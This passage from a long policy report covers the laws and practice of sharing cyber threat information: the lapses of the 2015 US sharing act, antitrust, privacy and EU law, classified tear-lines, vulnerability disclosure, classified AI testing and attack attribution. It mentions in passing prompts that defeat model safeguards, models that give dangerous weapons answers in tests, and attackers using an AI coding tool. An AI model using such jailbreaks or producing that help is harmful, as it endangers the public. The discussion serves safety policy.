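A company can still share information that falls outside the Act, or share while the Act has lapsed, if it satisfies the ordinary law. On antitrust, Mayer Brown referred companies to a joint policy statement that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission issued in April 2014. The agencies said that antitrust law should not impede legitimate cybersecurity sharing. They reasoned that technical data, such as the signature of an attack, is very different from the prices and production plans that competitors need in order to collude.

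Mayer Brown still treated the statement as usable in October 2025, within a week of the Act lapsing. But the agencies had withdrawn their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, so a company should confirm with them that the 2014 statement is still their policy before relying on it. Even if it is, the statement is weaker than the Act, because it describes how two federal agencies intend to use their powers and doesn't bind a state attorney general, a private plaintiff or a judge.

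This probably matters little for the malicious address, since few plaintiffs could explain how such a message had raised prices. A prompt that defeats safeguards is also technical, and the agencies' reasoning fits it fairly well. That reasoning applies to the dangerous test result only by analogy, because the statement concerns cybersecurity. The sender of such a result could ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a plan that a company has described in advance. The electricity industry's research institute obtained one in 2000 for an exchange of cybersecurity information. AI developers would have a better chance of a favourable answer if they limited the exchange to results needed for safety, left out release dates and customers, and let each company decide alone what to do next. A private agreement such as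 the one between the Forum's members can impose such limits, but it can't grant immunity from antitrust law.

Companies have to address privacy law separately. Mayer Brown also pointed to a Justice Department white paper on when the Stored Communications Act allows a communications provider to share threat data. A company without the 2015 Act's broad permission has to find an exception in the Stored Communications Act or remove enough from the message that the statute no longer applies. Confidentiality contracts can stop Birch from repeating what Alder tells it, but they can't remove the rights of Alder's customers.

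### Lapses, extensions and the vote in Congress

Congress gave the Act a fixed term, which ended on 30 September 2025. It has since renewed the Act only for short periods, each time in a law that funds the government. Bureaucracy Times takes the dates of the two lapses from CISA's guidance:

| Period | Status of the Act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed | The original term had ended |
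| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force | Stopgap funding law |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed | The first extension had ended |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force | Full-year funding law |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force | Another stopgap funding law |

*Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the last extension, to December, on 1 September. A company's exchanges from before a lapse keep their protection, as Mayer Brown explains, but anything it sends during one may not have any. Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security Committee, proposed a bill that would have retroactively protected exchanges made during the first gap. Short extensions also make planning difficult. A hub that takes six months to negotiate its membership agreement can't promise that the Act will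 be in force when the first member signs.

The committee's Republican chairman, Rand Paul, has blocked a long-term renewal, but his stated condition for supporting one has little to do with exchanges between companies. He told Roll Call that he would support it if Congress adopted an amendment making it illegal for federal officials to pressure social media companies to restrict speech. He objects to the Biden administration's contacts with the platforms, including CISA's efforts to influence the moderation of posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Peters has accused him of confusing the 2015 Act with the agency CISA, which has the same initials.

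The text of the Act partly supports Peters. Its definition of a cybersecurity threat already excludes actions that the First Amendment protects, so companies may not report a political post under the Act. But the exclusion wouldn't achieve what Paul wants, because officials can contact a social media company without using the Act. His amendment would create a new restriction on officials, and to get it he is using a bill that many of his colleagues want passed.

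Supporters of a long renewal have tried to bypass his committee. Section 1706 of the House's annual defence bill would extend the Act through 2035. It would also define AI, update the government's sharing procedures and require the government to remain able to share indicators in real time, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Thirty-five business associations asked congressional negotiators on 1 November to keep the section. Defining AI would not by itself bring dangerous test results under the Act. To protect those results, Congress would have to change the definition of a cyber threat indicator or write a separate protection for safety findings.

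Riley reports in *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law* that the House passed the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. In the Senate, a motion to begin debate on its own version had failed on 14 July, with 50 votes in favour and 46 against, because it needed 60. Senate Democrats voted against it, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited military action involving Iran and the size of the budget. The dispute is delaying the cyber-threat sharing law, which both parties broadly support.

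In early December 2026, Congress had not renewed the Act beyond 11 December. Negotiators were working on a final defence bill, which party leaders were reportedly considering joining to a funding law (Common Dreams, *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*). Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported that the White House had asked for a new stopgap until 31 March that would keep existing exceptions to ordinary funding rules. Given the past year, another short extension in that stopgap seems more likely than a lapse. But a funding law renews the Act only if its text includes the extension, so a company's lawyers should check the text on 12 December.

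A ten-year renewal may become easier in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers and Paul loses his chairmanship. Peters is retiring, but Maggie Hassan, the committee's next most senior Democrat, co-sponsors his bill to extend the Act unchanged. Daniel would prefer a medium-term renewal of the current text, which would give Congress time to write better definitions for AI.

### Meeting officials in private

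The 2015 Act protects particular pieces of information, but companies and officials also meet to discuss dangers in general terms and plan for them. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires most groups of outsiders that advise a federal agency to announce their meetings, admit the public and make their records available, and a bank is unlikely to describe its weak points in public.

In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security created the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) so that councils representing banks, power companies and other sectors could meet officials in private and give them joint advice. The department's secretary exempted CIPAC from the open-meeting law under Section 871 of the Homeland Security Act, which allows such exemptions for advisory committees. The department ended CIPAC in March 2025. Officials could still brief companies or meet them one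 at a time, but a working group drawn from several companies now had to ask its lawyers whether it counted as an advisory committee that must meet in public.

ANCHOR-CI, the department's successor to CIPAC, restores this protection only to the extent that the department has exempted it under section 871. The section requires the secretary to publish a notice of a committee's purpose and membership in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. A company can look there for the exemption and then check whether its own sector council or working group belongs to the committee. Even a complete exemption removes only the duties of the open-meeting law. Section 871 gives the secretary no power to block lawsuits or suspend antitrust law, so a bank that described a flaw in its software at an ANCHOR-CI meeting would still depend on the 2015 Act. An AI developer that described a dangerous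 test result to its competitors there would face the same antitrust risk as if it had called them directly.

### Permission without immunity in the European Union

European law also encourages companies to share, but it protects them much less when they do. The NIS2 directive of 2022, the EU's main cybersecurity law, requires member states to ensure that companies can voluntarily exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities, attackers' techniques and near misses. Companies covered by the directive must notify the authorities when they join or leave an exchange. The Digital Operational Resilience Act similarly lets banks share threat information within trusted communities, under rules that protect confidentiality. Neither law requires courts to dismiss claims over sharing, as American law does, and neither exempts exchanges from competition law.

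US and EU law differ more on data protection. A US company has to remove personal details that it knows are irrelevant to the threat. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for sharing any personal data, including data about the attacker. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that an internet address can be personal data. Companies usually rely on their "legitimate interests", which the regulation's preamble accepts as a basis for network security work if the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. They must also weigh those interests against the rights of the person concerned. Sharing the server's address would normally meet these conditions, but sharing a full copy of the email, with the clerk's name and the earlier conversation, probably would not.

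If Alder were in Frankfurt and Birch in New York, Alder would also need a lawful way to transfer personal data out of the EU, and the 2015 Act could not excuse it from that duty. EU law treats the AI messages much as US law does. NIS2 lists adversarial tactics among the things companies may share, which helps a developer that wants to report a prompt used to steal data. But the directive is about the security of networks and information systems, so it does not cover a test showing that a model can help someone make a nerve agent. European companies have one advantage over American ones because their permission to share has no expiry date.

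## Releasing warnings drawn from secret sources

The 2015 Act leaves the rules on classified information in place, so it does little to help a government agency warn a bank about a threat. Suppose the intelligence agency watching the criminal group's server reads the plans against Alder and Birch at noon on the Friday before the attack.

The server's address looks harmless and would help the banks most, but it would expose the agency's access if it became public. If the group has not yet used the server, no victim can have reported it, so the leak must come from inside. A careful group can test for leaks by mentioning a different address in each of its private channels and seeing which one appears in a government alert. Once the group abandons that channel, the agency loses every later warning the channel would have supplied.

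If the same address came from Alder's logs after the theft, releasing it would reveal only that Alder had noticed the attack. The risk of release therefore depends more on how the agency learned the address than on the address itself. If the agency can also find the address in an open source, it can release it at much less risk. Finding such a source should be getting easier. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), a review by the inspectors general of seven federal bodies, reports that a new programme supplies commercial threat intelligence to all 18 US intelligence agencies.

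### From classified report to public alert

If the agency has no public source to cite, it has to write a version of its report that hides where the information came from. The wording below is invented.

| Version | Text | Readers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified report | Files on the group's server show that on Monday it will email false invoices to Birch and eleven other banks, then enter through a flaw in a named remote-access product. The server's address follows. | Cleared officials who need it | Nothing |
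| Tear-line | Criminals plan to email false invoices to several US banks early next week and enter through remote-access software. The source is potentially credible. | Treasury staff and banks | The address, the product, the targets' names and the type of source |
| Public alert | Banks should watch for false invoices and check the security of remote-access software. | Anyone | The date and any sign of how good the evidence is |

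The agency that wrote the report, its originator, controls who else sees it. *ICD 710*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, makes originators responsible for classifying reports and setting any further limits on their distribution. They must make the two decisions separately, choosing the lowest classification and loosest limits that fit. One limit, "Originator Controlled", means that readers need the agency's permission to pass the contents on. Under that limit, a Treasury official who sees Birch's name in the report on Friday afternoon must get permission before telephoning Birch about it.

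The official needs a tear-line, a portion of the report that gives its substance without identifying sources or methods. The name comes from paper reports, which had the releasable text below a line where the reader could tear the page. ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive, requires a tear-line in most reports that contain threat information and carry the Originator Controlled marking. The writer may leave out anything that identifies the source, as well as covert action, counterintelligence and material that a foreign government supplied under restrictions. The remaining text must agree with the original. The writer may replace "Birch and eleven other banks" with "several US banks", but shouldn't describe a planned attack as a possible one.

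Even an accurate tear-line gives Birch's engineers much less to work with. Without the address they have nothing to block, and without the product's name they must check every remote-access tool the bank runs. They also can't judge how seriously to take the warning. The directive provides two labels for unevaluated domestic threats, "undetermined" and "potentially credible". An agency may use the second whenever it has some basis for judging the source credible, so the label could describe either the group's own files or a tip from an informant who was right once. Writers should add whatever context they can without exposing the source, and agencies must tell recipients if their view of the source changes.

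If the tear-line is too vague, the Treasury official can ask for a better one and even propose the wording, but the originator has to approve it. ODNI allows 24 hours for an urgent request, which requires a written justification and an imminent threat. A routine request generally takes up to seven days. An urgent request made on Friday afternoon would get an answer on Saturday, in time to warn Birch. A routine one might not get an answer until the following Friday, three days after Alder discovers the theft. If the agency refuses, it must give a reason, and the requester can appeal to the agency's head. Agency heads can take a dispute to the Director of National Intelligence. Only officials take part in this process, so Birch wouldn't hear about a refusal and couldn't contest it.

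The approved text still has to reach the banks. According to IC OIG, the Treasury's intelligence staff verify the intelligence, then a Treasury office repackages it at an unclassified level and emails notices to financial companies. This adds another check and, on a weekend, probably another delay.

Government departments themselves complain about this process. The Treasury's security operations centre told the inspectors that information from CISA had arrived several weeks or months after the attackers were active. The Treasury also reported that threat information from other agencies was typically classified, and that declassified versions often lacked context. Staff at Commerce and Justice could not move indicators from classified systems to the unclassified ones that needed protection. Some parts of the Defense Department waited weeks for enough detail to act.

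The inspectors nevertheless concluded that information sharing between agencies was generally timely and adequate. They counted sharing as timely if it happened in real time or "as quickly as operationally possible", so a warning could count as timely and still arrive too late to help. The complaints are a better guide for Birch, which has no security operations centre inside the government and is unlikely to receive warnings sooner than the Treasury does.

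Concern for secrecy can also interrupt the sharing of unclassified material. The Washington Times (2024) reported that an inspector general found a 93% fall between 2020 and 2022 in the number of indicators shared through the government's automated programme. The number fell because a single federal agency had stopped contributing, citing unspecified security concerns about moving data from its own system into the programme. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) received about 10.3 million indicators and defensive measures in 2024, up from about 1.1 million in 2023.

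### Reaching the defender without a public warning

The government can also give bank staff security clearances so that they can read warnings without the secrets removed. IC OIG reports that DHS authorised 256 clearances for private-sector partners in 2023 and 396 in 2024. The FBI authorised 12 and 19 in the same years, though it was still investigating the backgrounds of seven of the 19 candidates. These are yearly additions, so the total number of cleared people is larger. But the United States has more than 4,000 banks, and banking is only one of the 16 sectors that the government treats as critical infrastructure. The FBI can also grant short-term access after a shorter background check, which suits an emergency better.

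A secure briefing gives a cleared person the context that a tear-line leaves out. If Birch's head of security learns that the evidence comes from the group's own server, she can judge how much to spend on a response. She might order the remote-access software shut down over the weekend for "maintenance" without telling her engineers why. But she can't give them the address to block, so briefings work better for decisions about money and priorities than for technical defence.

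The government has also tried to apply secret indicators on companies' behalf. DHS's *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS)* describes a programme that gave classified information to a few accredited providers, which filtered their customers' traffic. If a computer at Birch tried to look up a domain on the secret list, the provider would block the connection. Birch would be protected without learning what was on the list. CISA's *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Fact Sheet* (2021) still offered the service to US organisations in general.

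Few companies used the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services programme at first. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program* (2014) counted 40 participating organisations, from only three of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. Two service providers were operating, and no others had joined since DHS took over the programme in February 2013. Vetting a new provider could take eight months. The providers received 50 to 60 threat indicators three times a week, and one provider told the auditors that most were unclassified and available elsewhere. Analysts had to review every indicator by hand and could not check whether it was accurate or unique to the programme.

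CISA closed the service in December 2023, along with a similar system that protected federal agencies. According to IC OIG, it had concluded that classified indicators were "more costly in technology and manpower than any assumed successes warranted". The phrase "assumed successes" suggests that CISA had no firm count of the attacks the service had stopped. Its conclusion is still strong evidence against this approach, because CISA had run the service for years. Blocking can also reveal what the defender knows. A group that finds its new domain blocked for every customer of one provider can draw the same conclusion as it would from a public alert. Cryptographic methods for comparing lists may reduce how much each side reveals, but they can't prevent this inference once a defender starts blocking.

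Full declassification gives every defender the address and the reasons for believing the warning, and outside researchers can check both. But the agency may lose its source, and it can't undo the release. Full declassification is therefore most attractive when the group has already found the intrusion, when the agency has another way in, or when the expected damage is worse than losing the source. An agency can also declassify the technical details without saying who it thinks is responsible.

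Quick unclassified release seems better than clearances or secret filtering for most indicators, because an indicator such as an IP address loses its value within days and is useful only to people who can enter it into a firewall. Clearances make more sense for the few people at large companies who decide what to protect first.

### Flaws a government might keep for itself

A software flaw raises a further problem, because the government may want to exploit it. Intelligence agencies break into foreign systems through zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. If an agency reports one, the maker can fix it, and the agency gradually loses that means of access. If the agency stays silent, banks and hospitals at home remain exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw.

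The United States weighs these interests in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, under a 2017 White House charter. An agency that finds a software flaw submits it to a board of agencies. The board considers how widely people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, how valuable it is for intelligence or law enforcement, and what would happen to American companies if the government's knowledge came out. It later reconsiders the flaws it decides to keep secret. Daniel (2026) recalls in *After the Flood*, written with Jason Healey, that the main government hackers, at the National Security Agency (NSA), wanted to disclose some flaws because they were so dangerous.

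In January 2020 NSA announced that it had found such a flaw in Windows 10 and reported it to Microsoft. Windows uses digital certificates to tell whether a program or website is genuine, but it failed to check all the curve parameters in certificates based on elliptic-curve cryptography. An attacker could choose parameters that made his own secret key appear to match a trusted authority's public key, then sign malicious software that Windows would accept as coming from a reputable company.

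NSA could have used this flaw to disguise its own tools. But government departments and much of American business ran Windows 10, and a foreign service might have found the same mistake. Microsoft released a fix on 14 January and publicly credited NSA, which made the advice to install it quickly more persuasive. Within two days, outside researchers had published working demonstrations of the attack, so disclosure helped only the customers who installed the fix in time.

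The Windows flaw was easier to release than the criminal server's address would be. Anyone could examine Windows, so the announcement didn't reveal an informant or a monitored network. NSA also didn't have to reveal how long it had known about the flaw. The case shows that the agency sometimes gives up a valuable flaw, but not how often, because the public doesn't hear about the flaws the government keeps secret.

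The official figures don't settle this either. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities to makers or the public in the 2023 fiscal year, of which 29 were new submissions and 10 were reconsiderations from earlier years. ODNI did not know how many the makers had fixed, although the law requires it to publish that number. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* adds that ODNI should have produced public figures going back to 2018 but had released only those for 2023. Congress's intelligence committees also receive the number of flaws submitted and the number excluded from review, but those figures are classified, so outsiders can't tell what share of the flaws the government disclosed.

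AI makes the process harder to run because it finds flaws much faster. Daniel and Healey argue that the coming increase requires changes to how the government decides which flaws to keep secret. A board that debates each flaw might manage dozens a year, but probably not thousands. On the defensive side, the Gold Eagle clearinghouse validates reports of AI-discovered flaws, removes duplicates and passes the reports to makers through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Mondaq. But the Department of War, which includes NSA, helps manage the clearinghouse, so before sending it a flaw, a company should ask whether the government may use that flaw while the maker is still working on a fix.

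### Whether an international body can keep the secret

Governments face a similar choice when they catch one another breaking a treaty. Suppose a state learns from an informant that a rival is building a secret uranium-enrichment plant. The state wants others to act, but they will want proof, and the proof could identify the informant. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) argues that states often want to reveal such violations but hold back to protect their sources and methods.

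Their solution is an international organisation that can keep secrets. The state gives its evidence to the organisation in confidence, and the organisation analyses and acts on the evidence without publishing it. In the example, inspectors could ask to visit the site and then report what they saw, so their own observations would replace the informant's account. This argument reverses a common view in political science that international organisations help mainly by making information public.

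Carnegie and Carson tested it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. They compiled new data on intelligence disclosures and examined all known cases of nuclear proliferation. After the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, member states shared more with it, and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. They return to the subject in a chapter of *Nuclear Proliferation* (Carnegie and Carson, 2020).

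The increase in sharing supports the theory more directly than the fall in undeclared facilities, which could have had other causes, such as the wider inspection rights that the IAEA began to obtain in 1997. Undeclared facilities are also hard to count, because those that nobody has found are missing from the data. And states may stay silent for reasons unrelated to their sources. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, an earlier paper by Carnegie and Carson on nuclear weapons, argues that publicising violations can weaken a rule, because other states learn how common cheating is and feel more threatened by it. A government that thinks this way might keep quiet even if disclosure would put none of its sources at risk, although it might still tell the IAEA in private.

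Secret evidence is also hard for the accused state and other outsiders to challenge. Iran had called material about its alleged weapons work forged, but the IAEA couldn't show Iran all of it. In 2009 the agency's director general urged the member states that had supplied the documents to let him give Iran copies. States that supply intelligence also gain influence over the organisation that receives it, because they choose what to share. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence creates risks for both intelligence agencies and inspectors, but considers it critical to verifying arms control agreements.

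A competent organisation can reduce this problem by testing evidence itself. In early 2003 the United States confidentially gave the IAEA documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. IAEA staff compared them with other records, and in March the director general told the UN Security Council that they weren't authentic. The IAEA had its own experts and access to independent information, so it could catch a mistake the US government had missed instead of having to trust what its members sent.

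### Classified tests of AI models

AI developers face the same secrecy rules when they ask the government to test their models. In November 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced joint testing of AI in areas including nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber security. The Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories joined the taskforce. The institute that chairs it has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI has run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers also supply versions with weaker safeguards. CAISI's latest agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, allow tests in classified environments.

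Ordinary classification doesn't cover a company's own information, such as Alder's logs, but for nuclear tests the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 can. It restricts data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, whoever produces it, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". How far the Act applies to private citizens working from public sources is uncertain. In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after others published similar material, so no higher court ruled on the question.

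Suppose a developer asks its unreleased model how to design a nuclear weapon, and the model gives a detailed answer. The developer's staff probably can't tell whether the design would work, so they ask a government laboratory. If an expert there tells them which parts are right and which are wrong, that information may itself be restricted. The laboratory might therefore give only a general verdict, or share details only with the developer's employees who have security clearances. The developer couldn't pass those details to a competitor whose next model might give the same answer, even if antitrust law allowed the conversation. It would be freer to describe the result of the nerve-agent test in the earlier example, because its own chemists produced that result without classified material.

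Some useful information can still be released in a form that resembles a tear-line. In August 2025 Anthropic described a tool it had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, to detect dangerous nuclear questions in conversations with its model. The agency had supplied a list of warning signs, written so that Anthropic's engineers were allowed to see it. By Anthropic's account, the tool sorted harmful from harmless conversations with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests, and the company planned to share its approach with the Forum. A competitor could then build a similar filter without learning what Anthropic's model had said about weapons, but it would still not know how close its own model was to giving real help.

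The government is now keeping cyber tests secret too. The executive order of June 2026 required agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The White House says agencies will share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves them free to withhold the details. If NSA tells a developer only that its model is covered, the developer can warn a competitor of that but not say which skill caused concern.

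There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Developers could train their models on published questions, which would make the results meaningless, and foreign intelligence services would be interested in a list of the attacks that worry NSA. But the secrecy extends well beyond the questions. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relays a report from unnamed sources that the administration had told the Commerce Department's testing body to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. In August the White House said that it did not plan to release details of its testing framework, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. A non-profit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration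 in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents anyway.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes publishing the thresholds that trigger a review while keeping the tests classified. Export controls have worked this way for decades. The government published the encryption key length that brought a product under the rules, so companies could work out their obligations, but kept its assessment methods secret. The comparison is imperfect, because a company can count the bits in a key but may need the classified test to find out how well its model can hack. The public screen De Mooy suggests, based on computing power or capability, would partly solve this. A developer knows how much computing power it used to train a model, so it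 could at least tell in advance whether to expect a review.

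## Deciding what to say about who was responsible

Alder can warn Birch about an attack without naming the attackers, as a tear-line can. But Alder's staff suspect a group that may work for a foreign state. They have to decide how much of that suspicion they can support, and whether Birch or anyone else needs to hear it.

### From the machine to the person who gave the order

Attribution involves four questions: which machine the attack came from, who operated it, which organisation the operator worked for, and who ordered the attack. Alder can read the server's address in its own logs on Tuesday morning, but the server may belong to a florist whose password the group stole. The person operating it may be a freelancer, and the freelancer's client may be a ministry that asked for customer records but not for money.

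| Question | Typical evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Which machine? | Connection logs, internet addresses, hosting records | Attackers rent servers, hijack them or relay traffic through several countries |
| Which operator? | Working hours, language in the code, reused tools and passwords | An impostor can change the clock, plant foreign words or copy another group's code |
| Which organisation? | Payments, informants, the same servers and kinds of target over several years | Groups trade and steal tools, and a contractor may have several clients |
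| Who ordered it? | Intercepted instructions, testimony, a motive | Documents can be forgeries, several parties may share a motive, and staff may act without orders |

Some of these fakes take much less work than others. Anyone can put a few words of Korean into a program in a minute, but an impostor would have to carry out attacks for several years to imitate a group's choice of targets over that time.

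*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2015) treats attribution as a judgement with degrees of certainty, which analysts can make well or badly. Technical staff work out how the attack happened, other analysts work out what kind of operation it was, and senior officials judge who was behind it and why. Each group checks its conclusions against those of the others. The certainty they need depends on what they plan to do. A 30% chance that spies were involved would be reason enough for Birch to search its mail server for them, but a government would want to be far more certain before imposing sanctions.

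Lindsay (2015), in *Tipping the Scales*, explains why attribution becomes easier as the stakes rise. An ambitious attack on a valuable target takes many steps, and the attacker may make a traceable mistake at any of them. The victim also has more reason to pay for a long investigation, and governments have more reason to help. Small attacks on ordinary victims often go unsolved because finding the culprit would cost more than the damage. The argument is persuasive, but the solved cases that support it could include some in which the attacker framed somebody else and was never discovered.

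### A false flag at the Winter Olympics

On 9 February 2018, as the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics began in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malicious software disabled the organisers' Wi-Fi and website, and some visitors couldn't print their tickets. Researchers at Cisco named the program Olympic Destroyer. Within days, security companies found similarities to the work of North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups.

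The most specific clue pointed to Lazarus, a North Korean group. Programs built with Microsoft's tools usually contain a hidden record of the tools' versions, called the Rich header. In one part of Olympic Destroyer, this record matched that of an older Lazarus program. But researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that the header listed a compiler from the 1990s, while the code around it had features of a much newer one. Somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus program to make investigators blame North Korea.

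This discovery didn't identify the forger. Greenberg (2019) recounts in his book *Sandworm* how Michael Matonis, a researcher at the security company FireEye, found a better lead in the infected documents that the attackers had emailed to their targets. He traced the servers behind the documents and eventually reached an internet domain that hackers had used in 2016 against American election officials. That connection was much harder to fake than a header, because an impostor would have had to prepare it two years before the Games.

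By late February 2018, anonymous American officials had told *The Washington Post* that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, was responsible. The US Department of Justice charged six GRU officers in October 2020, 32 months after the ceremony. Russia denied involvement, and no court has tried the officers.

### What a clue is worth

Investigators can use probability theory to combine clues of different strength. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone has vandalised a website and investigators initially think there is a 20% chance that a particular company did it. The odds are the chance that the company did it divided by the chance that it didn't, or 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. For each new clue, the investigators use Bayes' rule and multiply the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely they would be to see the clue if the company did it than if someone else did.

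They find that the traffic came from a network the company uses, which is six times more likely if the company did it than if it didn't. The vandals also used names that refer to the company. The last three rows show different ways of treating those names.

| Evidence so far | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| Network traffic | 6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Traffic and names, if impostors would seldom use them | 3 | 4.5 | About 82% |
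| Traffic and names, if an impostor would be just as likely to use them | 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Traffic and names, if an impostor would be twice as likely to use them | 0.5 | 0.75 | About 43% |

If anyone could have faked the names, and an impostor would have been as likely to use them as the company, they are no evidence that the company was responsible. They can even be evidence that it wasn't, since real culprits often hide their names and anyone framing a company has to use its name. The Lazarus header became this kind of clue once Kaspersky had exposed it as a forgery.

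Investigators can multiply the ratios only if the clues are independent once they have assumed who did it. An impostor who wanted to frame the company might rent servers on the same network and choose the names to match, so the two clues would tend to appear together and their combined ratio should be less than 6 × 3 = 18. The result also depends on the starting figure, so two investigators can agree about every clue and still disagree about the culprit. One who began at 5% and accepted both ratios would end at about 49%.

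The Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets standards for American analysts that attach words to such numbers. "Likely" means 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Analysts state separately how confident they are in the basis for the estimate. Birch would know from "likely, with low confidence" that the estimate could change with the next piece of evidence.

### Evidence that a rival would rather keep

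Competitors and foreign companies often hold better evidence. Alder has the malicious program, Birch has a copy of the email, and a hosting company knows who paid for the server. A bank in the suspected state may have seen the same group at work. Together they might identify the group, but each must decide whether to contribute before it knows what the combined evidence will show. They want to know that first, because the evidence could show that one of them had been careless or that one company's government had ordered the attack.

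Legal protection doesn't solve this, because the 2015 Act can stop a lawsuit over the sharing of an indicator but doesn't protect a company that the indicator shows to be the culprit. A company that helps to accuse its own government may also lose contracts or licences, or see its staff arrested. Companies sometimes publish anyway. Kaspersky, which is based in Moscow, released the evidence that undermined the case that North Korea was behind Olympic Destroyer, though it didn't name the GRU as the forger.

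Investigators can learn something from a refusal, but usually not much. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a guilty company would withhold its logs 90% of the time. An innocent one would withhold them 60% of the time, because its lawyers dislike releasing logs. Refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises a 20% suspicion to about 27%. If the investigators instead asked a narrow question, such as whether any of the company's machines had contacted one address on one day, perhaps only 10% of innocent companies would refuse. If guilty companies still refused 90% of the time, the ratio would be 9, and a refusal would raise the suspicion to about 69%. Refusing a narrow question is stronger evidence of guilt because innocent companies can answer it more easily.

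The RAND Corporation's *Stateless Attribution* (Davis et al., 2017) proposed giving responsibility for attribution to a global consortium of technical experts from companies and universities, with no governments as members, so that governments couldn't vote down an unwelcome finding. But the consortium would still need evidence from companies that answer to those governments, and intelligence agencies often have the best evidence of who gave an order.

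### Warning now and naming later

Alder doesn't have to wait for any of this before it warns Birch. The server's address may be useless within days, while American prosecutors took 32 months to charge anyone over the Olympics attack. A wrong address may lead Birch to block a florist for an afternoon, but a false accusation against a government can damage Alder for years. If a hub keeps accusations out of its technical alerts, a member from the accused country can also keep contributing to those alerts.

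Sometimes the culprit's identity affects what defenders should do, but Alder can often turn its suspicion into advice. If it thinks the group works for an intelligence service, it can tell Birch to check whether anyone has been reading executives' mail since the theft. Birch can do that without knowing which country Alder suspects. In some cases Alder never needs to reveal its suspicion to Birch, and an agency may have to keep its own conclusion secret permanently to protect a source.

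Publicly naming those responsible allows responses that a private technical warning can't. Governments need a name to bring charges, impose sanctions or rally allies. Earlier victims can re-examine incidents they thought they understood, outside experts can challenge the evidence, and the accused can respond, which matters if the accusation is wrong.

Public naming may also deter attackers, but the evidence for this is weak. In February 2018, the United States and Britain blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, a destructive attack that spread worldwide in 2017. Security researchers have since linked the GRU unit blamed for NotPetya to attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2022. Naming the unit didn't stop it, though nobody knows what it would have done otherwise. Egloff and Smeets (2021), in *Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks*, argue that more public attribution isn't always better. They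 advise governments to have a consistent goal and to assess the risks of each accusation separately.

Governments accuse other states sparingly. Canada's signals-intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), counts 13 incidents since 2014 that it and the Canadian government have officially attributed to states or state-affiliated groups.

In November 2025 the AI developer Anthropic announced that attackers had used its Claude Code tool against roughly 30 institutions, and it assessed "with high confidence" that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group, as Blaze Media's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack* reports. Anthropic could see the attackers' instructions to its own tool, which is unusually good evidence of how they worked. But its report contained no indicators, such as addresses, that other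 companies could search for or block, and some security researchers criticised the omission.

Releasing the technical details immediately is almost always the better rule. A public accusation can wait until the accuser has a definite use for it and enough evidence to withstand a denial.

### Several names for one group

Even a company that has decided to name a group has to choose among several names for it. Security companies each invent their own:

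| Suspected sponsor | Microsoft | CrowdStrike | Google's Mandiant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian military intelligence, the unit charged over Olympic Destroyer | Seashell Blizzard | Voodoo Bear | APT44 |
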